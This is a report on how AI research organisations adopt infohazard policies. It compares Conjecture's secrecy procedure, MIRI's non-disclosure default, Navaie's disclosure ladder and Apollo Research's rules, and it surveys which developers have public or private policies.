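# Adoption of shared infohazard policies by AI research organisations

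## What is an infohazard policy, and what counts as adopting one?

An infohazard policy is a set of written rules for handling research findings whose spread could cause harm. The rules cover which findings an organisation withholds and from whom, who decides, and how the organisation reviews those decisions. Conjecture, a young AI safety company, posted its *Internal Infohazard Policy* online in July 2022, hoping that other organisations would follow. Four months later, the company's leaders published a retrospective, *Conjecture* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022), in which they reported plenty of verbal support but no other organisation that had publicly committed to a similar policy.

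How bad a result that was depends on what one counts as adopting a policy, and on which findings the policy covers.

### Two senses of "infohazard"

The usual definition comes from a philosophy paper, Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes falsehoods, so a mistaken claim that a carcinogenic drug is safe does not count, even if it harms people. Because potential spread is enough, an unpublished result in a laboratory's files can already pose a hazard. Under this definition the hazard is the risk, but AI researchers usually use the term for the information itself.

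Bostrom also distinguished the forms that such information takes. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard. The idea of building a bomb from a fission reaction is an idea hazard, because it may be all a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible helps others copy it. Pointing to material already in the open literature creates an attention hazard, because it spares an adversary the search. Attention hazards matter a good deal in AI. For example, Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* treats even the news that the company uses, or is interested in using, a published technique for training networks faster as hazardous.

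The definition covers two kinds of information that people often confuse. Some information harms the person who learns it. Bostrom's examples include the ending of a film and, more seriously, a dying mother learning of her son's death. Other information doesn't harm the person who learns it, and may even benefit them, but endangers everyone else as it spreads. Conjecture is concerned only with this second kind, which some writers prefer to call an "exfohazard".

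When information could harm the person who hears it, a warning is often enough, because people can decide for themselves whether to listen. A warning does not protect third parties, who have no say in the conversation, which is why organisations need a rule.

### The AI findings at issue

Conjecture wrote its policy for capability insights, findings that help others build more powerful AI systems or build them sooner. A clear example is a new technique that trains neural networks faster. The company feared that such techniques would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, while nobody yet knows how to make it safe. Safety researchers who avoid capability work can still produce these insights as by-products of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

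Other findings are hazardous because they help with misuse. An example in biology would be a method for making a pathogen resist treatment. In computer security, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and exactly when they made the discoveries.

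Yet in July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two cryptographic attacks, one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a shortened version of the widely used AES cipher. The most likely reason for the difference is that the July attacks affected no system in use. If so, whether a finding is hazardous depends on who could use it and against what, as well as on its subject.

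Tests of dangerous capabilities are a harder case because the public has a strong interest in the results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can bring people with limited bioscience training to expert level or beyond on the tasks tested. The researchers acknowledged that reporting this creates an attention hazard, but argued that concealing it would obscure a fast-changing risk. They published only aggregate results and left out all operational detail.

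According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who run or publish studies of AI assistance in weapons development may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They often use harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, which leaves the size of the real risk very uncertain.

An infohazard policy can cover only some kinds of hazardous information. Conjecture's policy, for example, applies only to capability insights. A laboratory that screened its biology results but published all its training techniques would also have an infohazard policy, though the two policies would have almost no subject matter in common.

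### Trade secrets, security and model releases

In this report, an infohazard policy must address harm to other people, not just commercial harm to the organisation. Bostrom's typology also includes commercial harm, as an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that another firm obtains one's intellectual property and gains an advantage. A company that withholds a faster training method may be worried about either kind of harm, and outsiders can't tell which from its silence. A rough test is whether the organisation would still withhold the finding if no competitor could profit from it.

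*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposed a code of research practice that accepts both safety and commercial confidentiality as grounds for limiting disclosure. To restrict material as an infohazard, a committee would have to sign a written account of who could misuse it, how, and at what scale, and set a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. A firm that was only protecting a trade secret would struggle to write such an account honestly, so the requirement would help distinguish the two kinds of restriction. Navaie warned that without some such procedure, the infohazard exception could become "a cover for selective opacity".

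An infohazard policy sets out which information an organisation will protect, and information security is the separate work of protecting it with passwords, access permissions and defences against spies. Conjecture designed its rules to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones, by people who already had legitimate access, and left espionage to later policies. That focus makes sense because a leak can be likely even when each person is fairly reliable. If each of 30 people keeps a secret with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them keep it is *p* to the power of 30, which is 74% when each person is 99% reliable, 21% at 95% and 4% at 90%.

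Decisions about releasing a model concern who may use it. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being. That decision does not determine whether Google's researchers may publish how they built the model. A company could also do the reverse and sell access to a model while keeping its training methods secret. Decisions about access and publication are hard to separate only when a developer considers releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because the weights are themselves information that others can copy and build on.

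### Four degrees of uptake

"Adoption" can mean anything from praising a policy to having a standing arrangement between laboratories. Four degrees of adoption are worth separating because outsiders can observe much more at some than at others.

| Degree | What the organisation has done | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Called the policy good, without accepting any obligation | The statement of approval, if someone made it publicly |
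| Private adoption | Followed a policy internally without publishing it | Usually nothing, apart from hints and second-hand reports |
| Public adoption | Published a policy and declared itself bound by it | The text, its scope, who decides, and any visible breach |
| Shared policy | Followed the same or compatible rules as other organisations | Matching public texts, or a joint declaration |

Giving feedback on a draft policy does not mean approving it, let alone following it. In its post, Conjecture thanks several well-known researchers for their comments, including Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but notes that reviewers disagreed with some of the content.

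Private adoption is the hardest to count. Leahy and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, one other organisation had privately set up a similar policy. The true number in late 2022 may have been higher. An outsider who notices that a laboratory publishes little cannot tell whether the cause is an infohazard policy, competitive secrecy, or results that nobody thought worth writing up. Asking sometimes works, since Conjecture instructs its staff to admit, if asked directly, that they observe a policy of withholding certain things.

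An organisation has publicly adopted an infohazard policy only if the policy is published and the organisation accepts it as binding. Conjecture's policy met both conditions, as it was published and binding on all employees. Navaie's code is public and more detailed in places, but it remains a proposal until a laboratory, funder or journal adopts it. Merely promising not to publish capability research would not count either, because that leaves unclear who decides doubtful cases.

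Even when an organisation adopts a policy fully and publicly, outsiders can only compare what it publishes with what its rules allow. They cannot see the findings it withholds, or judge whether it was right to withhold them. Two proposals would let the public know that something is being withheld without revealing what it is. Navaie proposes a public log recording that a restriction exists, what categories of material it covers, who signed it and when they will reconsider it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with outside evaluators' reviews of AI developers, includes an option under which the developer could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the review.

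A shared policy has to apply to more than a single case. The December statement from Anthropic and OpenAI shows two rivals withholding comparable findings at the same time, but it contains no standing rules for later discoveries, so it does not meet the definition. Organisations can word their policies differently as long as their terms have compatible meanings. If "private" refers to a named list of people at one laboratory and to anyone in a friendly organisation at another, the label will mislead both.

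### The case for adopting in public

A laboratory that follows good rules privately may prevent just as many leaks as one that publishes them. The first reason Conjecture gave for publishing its policy was accountability. Once the policy is public, staff, funders and other researchers can hold the company to it, and a breach that becomes known does some damage to its reputation.

The poor record of secrecy in general strengthens the argument. Bostrom observed that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on keeping their dealings from scrutiny. Published rules give sceptics something specific to test, though they do not remove the grounds for suspicion. They also let readers point out flaws. One reader of Conjecture's post quickly noticed that a secret became harder to release the more people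 knew it, because every member of a secret project had to agree before the company relaxed its secrecy.

Publicity carries a risk, because a visible effort to conceal something can draw attention to its value. Nobody knows how common this "Streisand effect" is. Nonlinear, an incubator that compiled a digest of writing on infohazards, relayed the explanation that successful suppression leaves no trace, so observers see only the failures. The risk is probably small for a general policy, which identifies no particular finding. It is larger for a public log of the kind Navaie proposes, whose entries would have to be vague enough not to reveal the withheld material.

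Conjecture's other main argument is that infohazard policies make it easier for organisations to exchange information. Suppose a researcher at one laboratory discovers a capability insight during safety work and wants advice from a specialist at another. Without known rules, the researcher has to find out whom the specialist might tell, negotiate terms, and hope they both understood those terms the same way. Many people would say nothing, and the two laboratories might duplicate the work. If both laboratories have published compatible policies, each knows in advance what the other may pass on and to whom.

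Two laboratories could get this benefit by showing each other their rules in confidence, but this scales badly. Ten organisations would need 45 separate exchanges, compared with ten published policies, and a newcomer would need ten more.

Sharing information between organisations also increases the number of people who could leak it, so it matters whom the rules allow to know. By Conjecture's arithmetic, two organisations of 30 people, each person 99% reliable, would have only a 55% chance of keeping a shared secret. If the rules restrict it to five named people on each side, the chance rises to 90%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently and are equally discreet, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but telling fewer people does reduce the risk of a leak.

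Organisations keep to such an arrangement mostly to protect their reputations. Conjecture said in 2022 that trust between organisations rested on the expectation that anyone who leaked an agreed secret would permanently damage their reputation, and it thought this was sufficient because alignment was a small field. The threat weakens as the field grows, and it does little to deter someone who can leak without being identified.

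## What do the written policies require?

Conjecture asks its staff to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeat the infohazard policy, and it dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, so internal enforcement does not rely on reputation alone. Most of the policy covers more routine matters, such as which projects are secret and who keeps the list of people who know about them.

### What Conjecture's policy covers

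The policy binds interns and collaborators as well as employees, and does not apply to conversations they had before it took effect. Because it is limited to capability insights, a finding that would merely embarrass the company falls outside it. Conjecture gave five examples of leaks that staff should presume to be hazardous:

- code that trains networks faster
- a new technique for training networks faster
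- a new, specific theory that leads to such techniques
- the news that Conjecture has used, built or deployed a published technique for faster training
- the news that Conjecture is interested in doing so

All five items on the list concern the speed of training. The list does not include methods that make a finished model reason better without changing its training, although these would also help others build more powerful systems. The rule for new work is much broader. Any technical or conceptual project that could "conceivably lead to capabilities progress" should start out secret.

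Conjecture softened this in its advice to staff, which is not part of the policy. Staff may discuss an idea without treating it as secret if it would help alignment and has a very small chance of improving capabilities. The company did not say how small the chance has to be.

### From secret to public

The project's leader and an "infohazard coordinator" assign each new project one of three levels.

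| Level | Who may know | What it takes to lower the secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals, who can include outsiders | Every project member and the coordinator agree to make the project private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and one other laboratory | Every project member agrees to publish, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Everyone | Nothing further, and the company cannot take the information back |

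Conjecture classifies whole projects and code repositories where it can, because single ideas are hard to track and people manage one secret better than a hundred. The drawback is that harmless details become secret along with the dangerous ones.

Every secret or private project has an access document, which lists the people or groups who know about it and any details that members may share with a wider group. Everyone who knows the secret has to agree before those details are shared. The details then count as private, so they still cannot appear in a paper or a forum post.

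Conjecture's coordinator, chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to every secret and private project. Anyone can ask Leahy to make a new project secret, and Leahy needs a good reason to refuse. Making an existing project more secret is harder. The person who proposes it has to make the case and take care to avoid the Streisand effect.

A member who wants to tell one more person a secret speaks to the project leader and then informs the other members. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. If no one objects, the coordinator can still veto the addition, but should do so only based on private information. Making the project private or public, by contrast, requires every member's consent, so a single objector can block it.

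Publication also requires outside reviewers. In July 2022 Conjecture listed Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as people it was considering, and said it was still contacting candidates. The version on the company's website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), keeps the requirement but lists no reviewers. It is therefore unclear whether anyone agreed to serve, or how many people would make up a strong majority.

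Under Conjecture's policy, staff should pass on secret and private information by word of mouth where possible, because writing leaves traces and a shared document can preserve passages that its author deleted. This is in tension with Conjecture's wish for accountability. If someone later questions a decision, there may be little written evidence of who knew what, or why they withheld it.

Conjecture's policy requires the immediate dismissal of anyone who deliberately leaks a secret, including senior managers. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate and must explain the decision to the people who knew the secret. If Leahy is the suspect, Gabriel Alfour, another of the company's leaders, takes over, and the company may call in outside reviewers. Conjecture promised to treat mistakes more leniently, particularly in the first months, because it wanted staff to report them quickly.

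The company also expected secrecy to wear people down. Its staff were mostly young immigrants who socialised largely with colleagues and talked with them about work. Conjecture considered, but did not promise, making sure that nobody worked only on secret projects and giving each secret group a trusted confidant who would know the outline of the work but no technical details. Each confidant would be one more person who could leak information. Conjecture considered these measures partly for the sake of its staff and partly because it thought stressed or isolated people were more likely to leak.

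### How fast the risk of a leak grows

Conjecture bases its case for short access lists on the probability of a leak. If *n* people each keep every secret with probability *p*, independently of one another, the probability that they all do is *pⁿ*. The table shows the company's figures for 30 people and adds the largest group that would still have at least a 90% chance of keeping everything secret.

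| Chance that one person keeps every secret | Chance that all 30 people do | Largest group with at least a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 10 people |
| 95% | 21% | 2 people |
| 90% | 4% | 1 person |

The last column is the better argument for the policy because it shows that even when staff are very reliable, a secret is reasonably safe only among about ten of them. Conjecture went further and concluded that secrets shared with the whole company "will leak out". That is about right for the two lower reliability figures, but at 99% the odds are nearly three to one against a leak.

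People's leaks are probably not independent. Colleagues go to the same parties and use the same messaging software, so whatever causes one of them to leak may cause several to leak. This makes the group safer than the formula implies, because the leaks are concentrated in fewer cases. In the extreme case, where either everybody leaks or nobody does, 30 people are as reliable as one.

The opposite extreme is a group in which no two people ever leak in the same case. The chances of a leak then add up, and at 99% reliability the group keeps its secrets with a probability of 1 − 30 × 0.01, or 70%. So if each person is 99% reliable, the true figure is between 70% and 99% however the leaks are related, and Conjecture's 74% is near the pessimistic end. At 95% reliability the range is 0% to 95%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that leaks are independent.

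How reliability varies between people also matters. If 29 people never leak and the thirtieth leaks with probability 30%, average reliability is still 99%, and the group has a 70% chance of keeping the secret. All of the risk comes from that one person, so excluding anyone else would not reduce it. Conjecture said it would rather not employ people who have trouble keeping secrets, but admitted that it could not select perfectly and that most people are bad at predicting their own behaviour.

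Finally, the figures have no time period attached. Conjecture noted that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If each person has a 99% chance of staying silent in any one year, independently of other people and other years, the chance that all 30 stay silent for five years is 22%. The company offered no evidence for any of its three values of *p*, so the arithmetic supports telling fewer people but can't be used to work out how many people to tell.

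### What readers objected to

The chance of unanimous agreement follows the same formula. If each member of a secret project independently has a 90% chance of favouring release, three members will all agree 73% of the time and ten members only 35% of the time. A large group is therefore more likely to leak a secret and less likely to release it officially. One reader pointed out that big groups would find it harder to lower secrecy, and wanted the number of approvals required to grow more slowly than the number of members.

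In the comments on Conjecture's post, a reader from Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, opposed deciding by consensus in any organisation that has to move fast. The reader suggested making one person responsible for the decision or requiring a set number of vetoes to block it. The reader also warned that outside reviewers tend to take months over what a company expects to take days. Conjecture could ask them to agree in advance to vote within, say, a month.

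The same reader worried that Leahy, as the chief executive and the only person who knew every secret, would have nobody with whom to think through the company's whole strategy. The reader suggested letting a second person know everything, which would add little risk. If that person is 99% reliable, each secret's chance of being kept falls by about one percentage point.

A busy coordinator could also become a bottleneck. The reader proposed answering requests to share private information on the same day, requests to add a collaborator to a secret project within two days, and requests to change a project's level within five working days. If answers took longer, teams might put off asking and work for months without a specialist who could have sped them up.

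Conjecture intended some of this slowness. In one of its training scenarios, an employee at a social event hears an idea related to a secret project and may not get another chance to discuss it. The employee should say nothing about the project, and the company called the delay "a feature and not a bug". Such delay is reasonable before publication, which nobody can undo. Requiring unanimity to move a project from secret to private is harder to justify, when the effect may only be to let colleagues hear about it.

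Roman Leventov, another commenter, objected that the policy describes a process and gives five examples, but offers no criteria for deciding whether to treat an idea as hazardous. Project leaders and the coordinator make that judgement. Conjecture partly conceded the point in July, when it promised to write better guidelines for assigning levels after trying the policy for some months. The version on Conjecture's website contains neither the promise nor the guidelines.

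The lack of criteria causes the most harm when someone wants to release a finding. The rule "if in doubt, make it secret" works for new projects, but members and outside reviewers have to vote on release without a common test of what is safe to publish, and even specialists disagree on this.

One commenter asked for a report after six months on how the policy was working, but noted that a frank report might itself leak something. Leahy and colleagues published their retrospective after four months. They confirmed that the company would keep infohazards siloed while starting to publish its other work faster and with less polish. They did not report how many projects were secret, how long decisions took or whether anything had leaked, so the objections about delay remain untested.

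### MIRI's rule of non-disclosure by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, adopted a presumption of secrecy before Conjecture did, announcing a much shorter rule in November 2018. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) explained that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI confirmed in *2018 in review* (2019) that the policy applied to its research overall.

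MIRI's presumption against disclosure covers more than Conjecture's. MIRI keeps even harmless results internal until someone gives a reason to release them, while Conjecture lets a project be public from the start if it has no conceivable bearing on capabilities.

Soares mainly argued that nobody can tell early on which theoretical insights will speed up AI, and he gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors cannot grow unnoticed. It makes computation more trustworthy but no faster, so a similar discovery would be safe to spread widely. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. MIRI's work might resemble either, and finding out could take years, so Soares favoured caution and potentially very long delays.

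Another argument was that confidentiality helped researchers think more freely. MIRI's staff reported that they shied away from ideas whose implications for capabilities they had not yet checked. They said they thought more freely and ranged more widely at closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside. These are the staff's own impressions, with no comparison of what they produced. Still, they point to a real difference between the policies. MIRI wanted to restrict what left the organisation so that colleagues could talk freely within it, while Conjecture also restricted sharing between its own projects.

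Some of MIRI's reasons for not publishing had nothing to do with harm. Soares thought that writing up half-formed ideas took time away from research, and that few outsiders would find them useful. Outsiders therefore could not infer that MIRI had found something dangerous just because it did not publish.

Soares expected the rule to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, receive less scientific feedback, give donors less to judge it by, and take on the social and administrative burden of keeping secrets. It planned to work hard only on offsetting the damage to recruitment. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the rule earlier, and it went ahead partly because money had become less scarce. The announcement left out most of the procedures that Conjecture later specified, including who would make the decisions and when they would be reconsidered.

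### Navaie's ladder and review committee

Navaie's code of July 2026, called ECAISA, starts from the opposite presumption, that researchers publish by default and have to justify each exception. The code covers only research that makes claims about safety or alignment. It would not cover a faster training method, the kind of finding Conjecture wrote its policy for, if the laboratory that found it made no safety claim about it.

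Navaie sets out four levels of disclosure:

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law permits, the evaluation procedure and overall results |
| L1, public with redactions | The same material without sensitive prompts, model weights or details of attacks, plus a recorded reason |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders such as teams that will try to replicate the result |
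| L3, delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, and the material once the risk has fallen or safeguards exist |

No level permits secrecy that is permanent or unknown to outsiders. Navaie compares the arrangement to that of drug companies, which keep their manufacturing routes secret but publish trial protocols and side-effect data. Similarly, a laboratory could publish the evidence for a safety claim while withholding material that would help others build more capable systems.

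A committee must approve each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not take part in the study, and at least one outside expert on the subject. A company may substitute its own safety team for the outside expert when the relevant knowledge is proprietary. It still needs a named external reviewer if it claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk. If a claim would justify deploying a system, the company needs a standing body that keeps minutes.

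The committee's signed account follows a template with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and at what scale
- how plausible the harm is and how large it would be
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce it
- which disclosure level applies
- a date or condition for considering wider release

Any missing part is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. The members sign the decision in the publication and the public log so that critics know whom to question.

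Anyone can appeal a restriction on the grounds that it is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the date for reconsidering it has passed. A second committee, at least half of whose members must be new, then reviews the case. Appeals about dates and membership should be easy to bring, because the log contains both. Challenging the threat assessment will be much harder for someone who can see only the type of material withheld and a brief reason.

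Nobody has yet shown that the procedure works. Navaie tested the code's general scoring system on eight published papers, with a second person scoring three of them, but did not run an infohazard committee. Navaie also expects few laboratories to adopt the code if their rivals do not.

Navaie sets no deadline for the committee, which leaves it open to the objection about slow reviewers. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, proposed a lighter internal board with at least one member each from a laboratory's technical safety, governance and security teams. Its members would skim each paper, exempt the clearly harmless ones and review the rest within about two weeks. At the publication rates of the time, they expected only three to ten papers and models to need a full review. They also warned that board members, as insiders, might fear retaliation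 if they opposed a paper their managers wanted to publish.

Another of their proposals sets out how a withheld finding could later be published. Researchers would write up the finding, timestamp it and store it in an encrypted repository. When another team published something sufficiently similar, the researchers would release their own paper and explain why they had held it back. If no similar work appeared within a set time, they could choose to publish anyway. Somebody would still have to judge what counts as sufficiently similar.

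### One finding under two procedures

These rules can lead to very different decisions about the same discovery, as an invented example shows. Four researchers are studying how to make it easier to work out, from a neural network's internal activity, why it gives the answers it does. They discover a training method that keeps fewer parts of the network active at once. The resulting networks are much easier to interpret and cost 30% less to train, so a developer could do about 43% more training on the same budget.

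At Conjecture, the method would match one of the five presumptive infohazards. The researcher who noticed the saving should take it privately to the project leader or to Leahy, who could split off a secret project from the public one. The access document would list five people, the four researchers and Leahy. The team could add a specialist from another laboratory to get their help, but the rule on joint projects would then require adding that laboratory's coordinator too. If each of these seven people is 99% reliable, the chance that they all keep the secret is 93%.

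The team could not easily publish the interpretability result alone, because the same method produces both benefits. Full publication would require every member to consent twice, Leahy to agree to make the project private, and then a strong majority of the outside reviewers to approve. Any member could block it by refusing, and no rule sets a date for asking again. Most likely, a handful of people would use the method for safety research and nobody else would hear of it.

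The researchers would want to claim publicly that their method makes networks easier to interpret, and under Navaie's code they would by default release enough for others to check that claim. They would have to convince a committee before withholding the training recipe. The template's question about misuse fits this case badly, since a company that used the savings to train a larger model would be using the method as intended. The committee could still write that any developer might build more powerful systems sooner, but would then have to estimate the harm. If it found the case convincing, it might publish the interpretability results without the recipe, give the recipe to vetted replicators, and schedule a review of the decision in a year.

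| | Conjecture's policy | Navaie's code |
|---|---|---|
| The interpretability result | Stays secret along with the method | The team publishes it without the recipe |
| People outside the team who can use the method | Those whom the team adds by name | Vetted replicators |
| If the decision-makers cannot agree | Secrecy continues | The restriction lacks approval |
| What the public learns | Nothing about this project | That a recipe exists, who restricted it and when they will reconsider |
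| When someone reconsiders | When a person proposes it | On the agreed date or condition, or after an appeal |

Conjecture's procedure protects better against a rival who could guess the method from the published results, while Navaie's gets a useful safety result to many more researchers. Which matters more depends on how much a 30% saving would speed up AI development, and neither procedure includes a way to measure that.

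The difference grows if another laboratory publishes the same method six months later. Under Navaie's code, the committee would have little reason to maintain the restriction, and under the proposal by Wasil and colleagues, the team would release its paper at once. Conjecture's staff would still have to stay silent about their use of the method, because news that the company uses a published technique for faster training is a presumptive infohazard.

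Two laboratories that followed these different rules would also struggle to work on the method together. Navaie's code would require one to record the restriction in a public log. Conjecture's policy would forbid the other from revealing that the project exists, and even a vague log entry would need consent from every member and approval from the outside reviewers.

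## Which AI organisations have adopted one?

By November 2022, four months after Conjecture published its infohazard policy, Leahy and colleagues had found many people and organisations "verbally supportive". They had found no organisation that followed the policy publicly and one, which they did not name, that followed it privately.

This is one company's account. Conjecture would probably have heard about a public commitment, because the field was small and it had asked others to follow its example, but it could easily have missed private adopters. Four months was also a short time for another organisation to draft rules, consult its staff and publish the result.

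The claim also depends on what counts as "similar". MIRI's 2018 non-disclosure rule was already public, but Leahy and colleagues may not have counted it because it included few procedures.

Ben Pace, commenting under the retrospective, called the policy "pretty thoughtful" but disagreed with parts of it. Conjecture reported that other alignment laboratories had been more eager to coordinate than it expected. It mentioned workshops, feedback and a general culture of mutual support, none of which requires an organisation to give up any control over what it publishes.

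### Apollo Research

The clearest later adopter is Apollo Research, which audits advanced AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. In July 2023, eight months after Conjecture's retrospective, it published rules for handling its own findings (Apollo Research, 2023). These rules cover more than Conjecture's because Apollo worried both that bad actors might exploit its results on dangerous capabilities and that its insights into how AI works might speed up progress without a matching gain in safety.

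Every new Apollo project starts as secret, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to justify doing so. Apollo's secrecy levels have the same names as Conjecture's and nearly the same meanings. A private project, for example, is open to all Apollo staff and sometimes a few outsiders. Apollo wrote that its experience with infohazard policies had informed the scheme. Some of that experience probably came from Conjecture, because Lee Sharkey, who made suggestions on Apollo's draft, had worked there.

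The two organisations differ most in who decides. By default, Apollo's director (Marius Hobbhahn at the time) sets each project's level after consulting whoever proposed it. Apollo said it might give trusted outsiders a say in future. Its procedure should be much faster than Conjecture's unanimous vote and outside review. It also prevents one reluctant colleague from blocking a paper indefinitely, but leaves a project member who thinks a paper is dangerous without a veto.

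More than two years later, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) kept the strictest level as the default for new projects and added that the organisation redacts sensitive information from its publications. The text is brief, but it suggests that Apollo followed through on the rules it set in 2023, when it was a new organisation.

Apollo and Conjecture do not quite have a shared policy, because their rules differ on who can make a secret project private. Under Apollo's rules the director can do so, while Conjecture's require every project member and the coordinator to agree. The two organisations would need to settle which rule applied before starting a joint secret project.

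### Orthogonal, EleutherAI and ARC Evals

Orthogonal, a European non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, endorsed Conjecture's infohazard policy and stated its own intentions, but did not bind itself to a procedure. In *Orthogonal*, the group's 2023 founding announcement, its founder, Leake, recommended the policy as a model for internal sharing and promised significant caution with capability findings. Leake thought unlisted posts were a reasonable default for publishing. Anyone with the link can read an unlisted post, so this limits how many people notice a finding more than it controls who can read it.

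EleutherAI, an open-source research collective, would have found Conjecture's rules hard to follow even if it had wanted to, because an open community has limited ability to contain information. While Conjecture was still drafting its policy, Leahy, who had co-founded EleutherAI before Conjecture, said that the collective had never had a rule of releasing everything. It weighed the benefits and harms of each publication, and would not have released a model that surpassed the state of the art. Leahy also said that difficulties with infohazards at EleutherAI had helped to motivate Conjecture's policy.

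Some organisations consider infohazards carefully and decide to publish more. ARC Evals, a team that tested whether language models could pose catastrophic risks, was moving towards sharing more of its work. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argued that information about what existing models can do makes society significantly better at handling the risks. Its author was encouraging the team to publish more, including agent design details that might slightly improve on the state of the art, if they were hard to separate from the test results. Conjecture's policy would presumably treat many such details as secret.

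### Anthropic

Anthropic is the best-documented case of private adoption, because an employee confirmed that it has a procedure. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the company's research into three areas: capabilities research, which makes AI systems better at tasks of any sort; "alignment capabilities", which develops training methods that make them more helpful, honest and harmless; and "alignment science", which tests how well those methods work. Anthropic generally did not publish capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up progress. That reason concerns harm to other people, although a company that sells AI models also benefits commercially from not publishing such work.

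Anthropic was similarly cautious about showing what its models could do. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying Claude once the gap with publicly available models had narrowed.

One reader objected that Anthropic's categories did not separate hazardous research from safe research. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, counted as alignment work but also made models more useful and valuable. The reader also cited Hyena, a neural network design from Stanford meant to handle much longer texts with less computation. Its designers drew on published interpretability research, which Anthropic would have classed as alignment science.

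An Anthropic employee replied that the company did not consider any research area automatically safe to publish. It decided case by case, weighing the expected safety benefit against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and it had a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. The employee thought it would be irresponsible to describe in detail what the company regarded as safe.

This exchange dates from 2023, and a search found no newer wording. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is at least consistent with it, since the company published two cryptographic attacks in July and withheld others in December. But outsiders do not know who carries out the review, what test they apply or how often they have stopped a paper.

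In a later forum discussion of Anthropic's internal policies, one participant proposed a compromise in which a company could show a policy to an outside auditor, who would publish an opinion on its quality. An auditor could examine an infohazard review this way without revealing the examples or criteria that made the company reluctant to publish it.

### The other large developers

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. This prediction does not specify which findings to withhold or who decides. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had since issued new principles that focus less on a future AGI and more on present issues.

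A limited web search up to December 2026 found no public infohazard policy from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Google DeepMind does have a publication embargo, but apparently to protect its competitive position.

Outside ratings are little help in identifying which companies have adopted such a policy. Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs the website AI Lab Watch, scored companies on whether they share information about incidents, risks and capabilities while withholding some capabilities research. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%, and Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored zero. Each score combines sharing and withholding, so a company could earn its points by reporting incidents without withholding any research.

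The table classifies each organisation by the available evidence. "No public policy found" means that a search found no published policy, and the organisation may well have an unpublished one.

| Organisation | Closest degree of uptake | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Public adoption (2018) | Keeps most results internal unless it decides to release them |
| Conjecture | Public adoption (2022) | Published its procedure and made it binding on all employees |
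| Apollo Research | Public adoption (2023, restated 2025) | "the burden of proof is on reducing the privacy level" |
| Anthropic | Private adoption, publicly acknowledged (2023) | On capabilities research: "We generally don't publish this kind of work" |
| Orthogonal | Endorsement (2023) | Leake called Conjecture's document "a sensible precedent" |
| EleutherAI | Case-by-case judgement, no written policy found | Leahy's description of how it weighed each publication |
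| OpenAI | No public policy found | "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing" (2018) |
| Google DeepMind | No public policy found | A publication embargo, apparently for competitive reasons |
| Meta | No public policy found | None |
| Redwood Research | No public policy found | None |

### An industry scheme for biology results

None of these organisations has declared a shared policy with another. The nearest thing to one is an *Issue Brief* on biology evaluations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief recommends how much developers should disclose when they test whether a model could help someone misuse biology.

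Under this scheme, developers would publish the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations of a study. They would share detailed methods and full threat models (descriptions of how someone might cause harm) only with trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers. They would disclose specific weaknesses in a model only to those who need to act on them. A developer could share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

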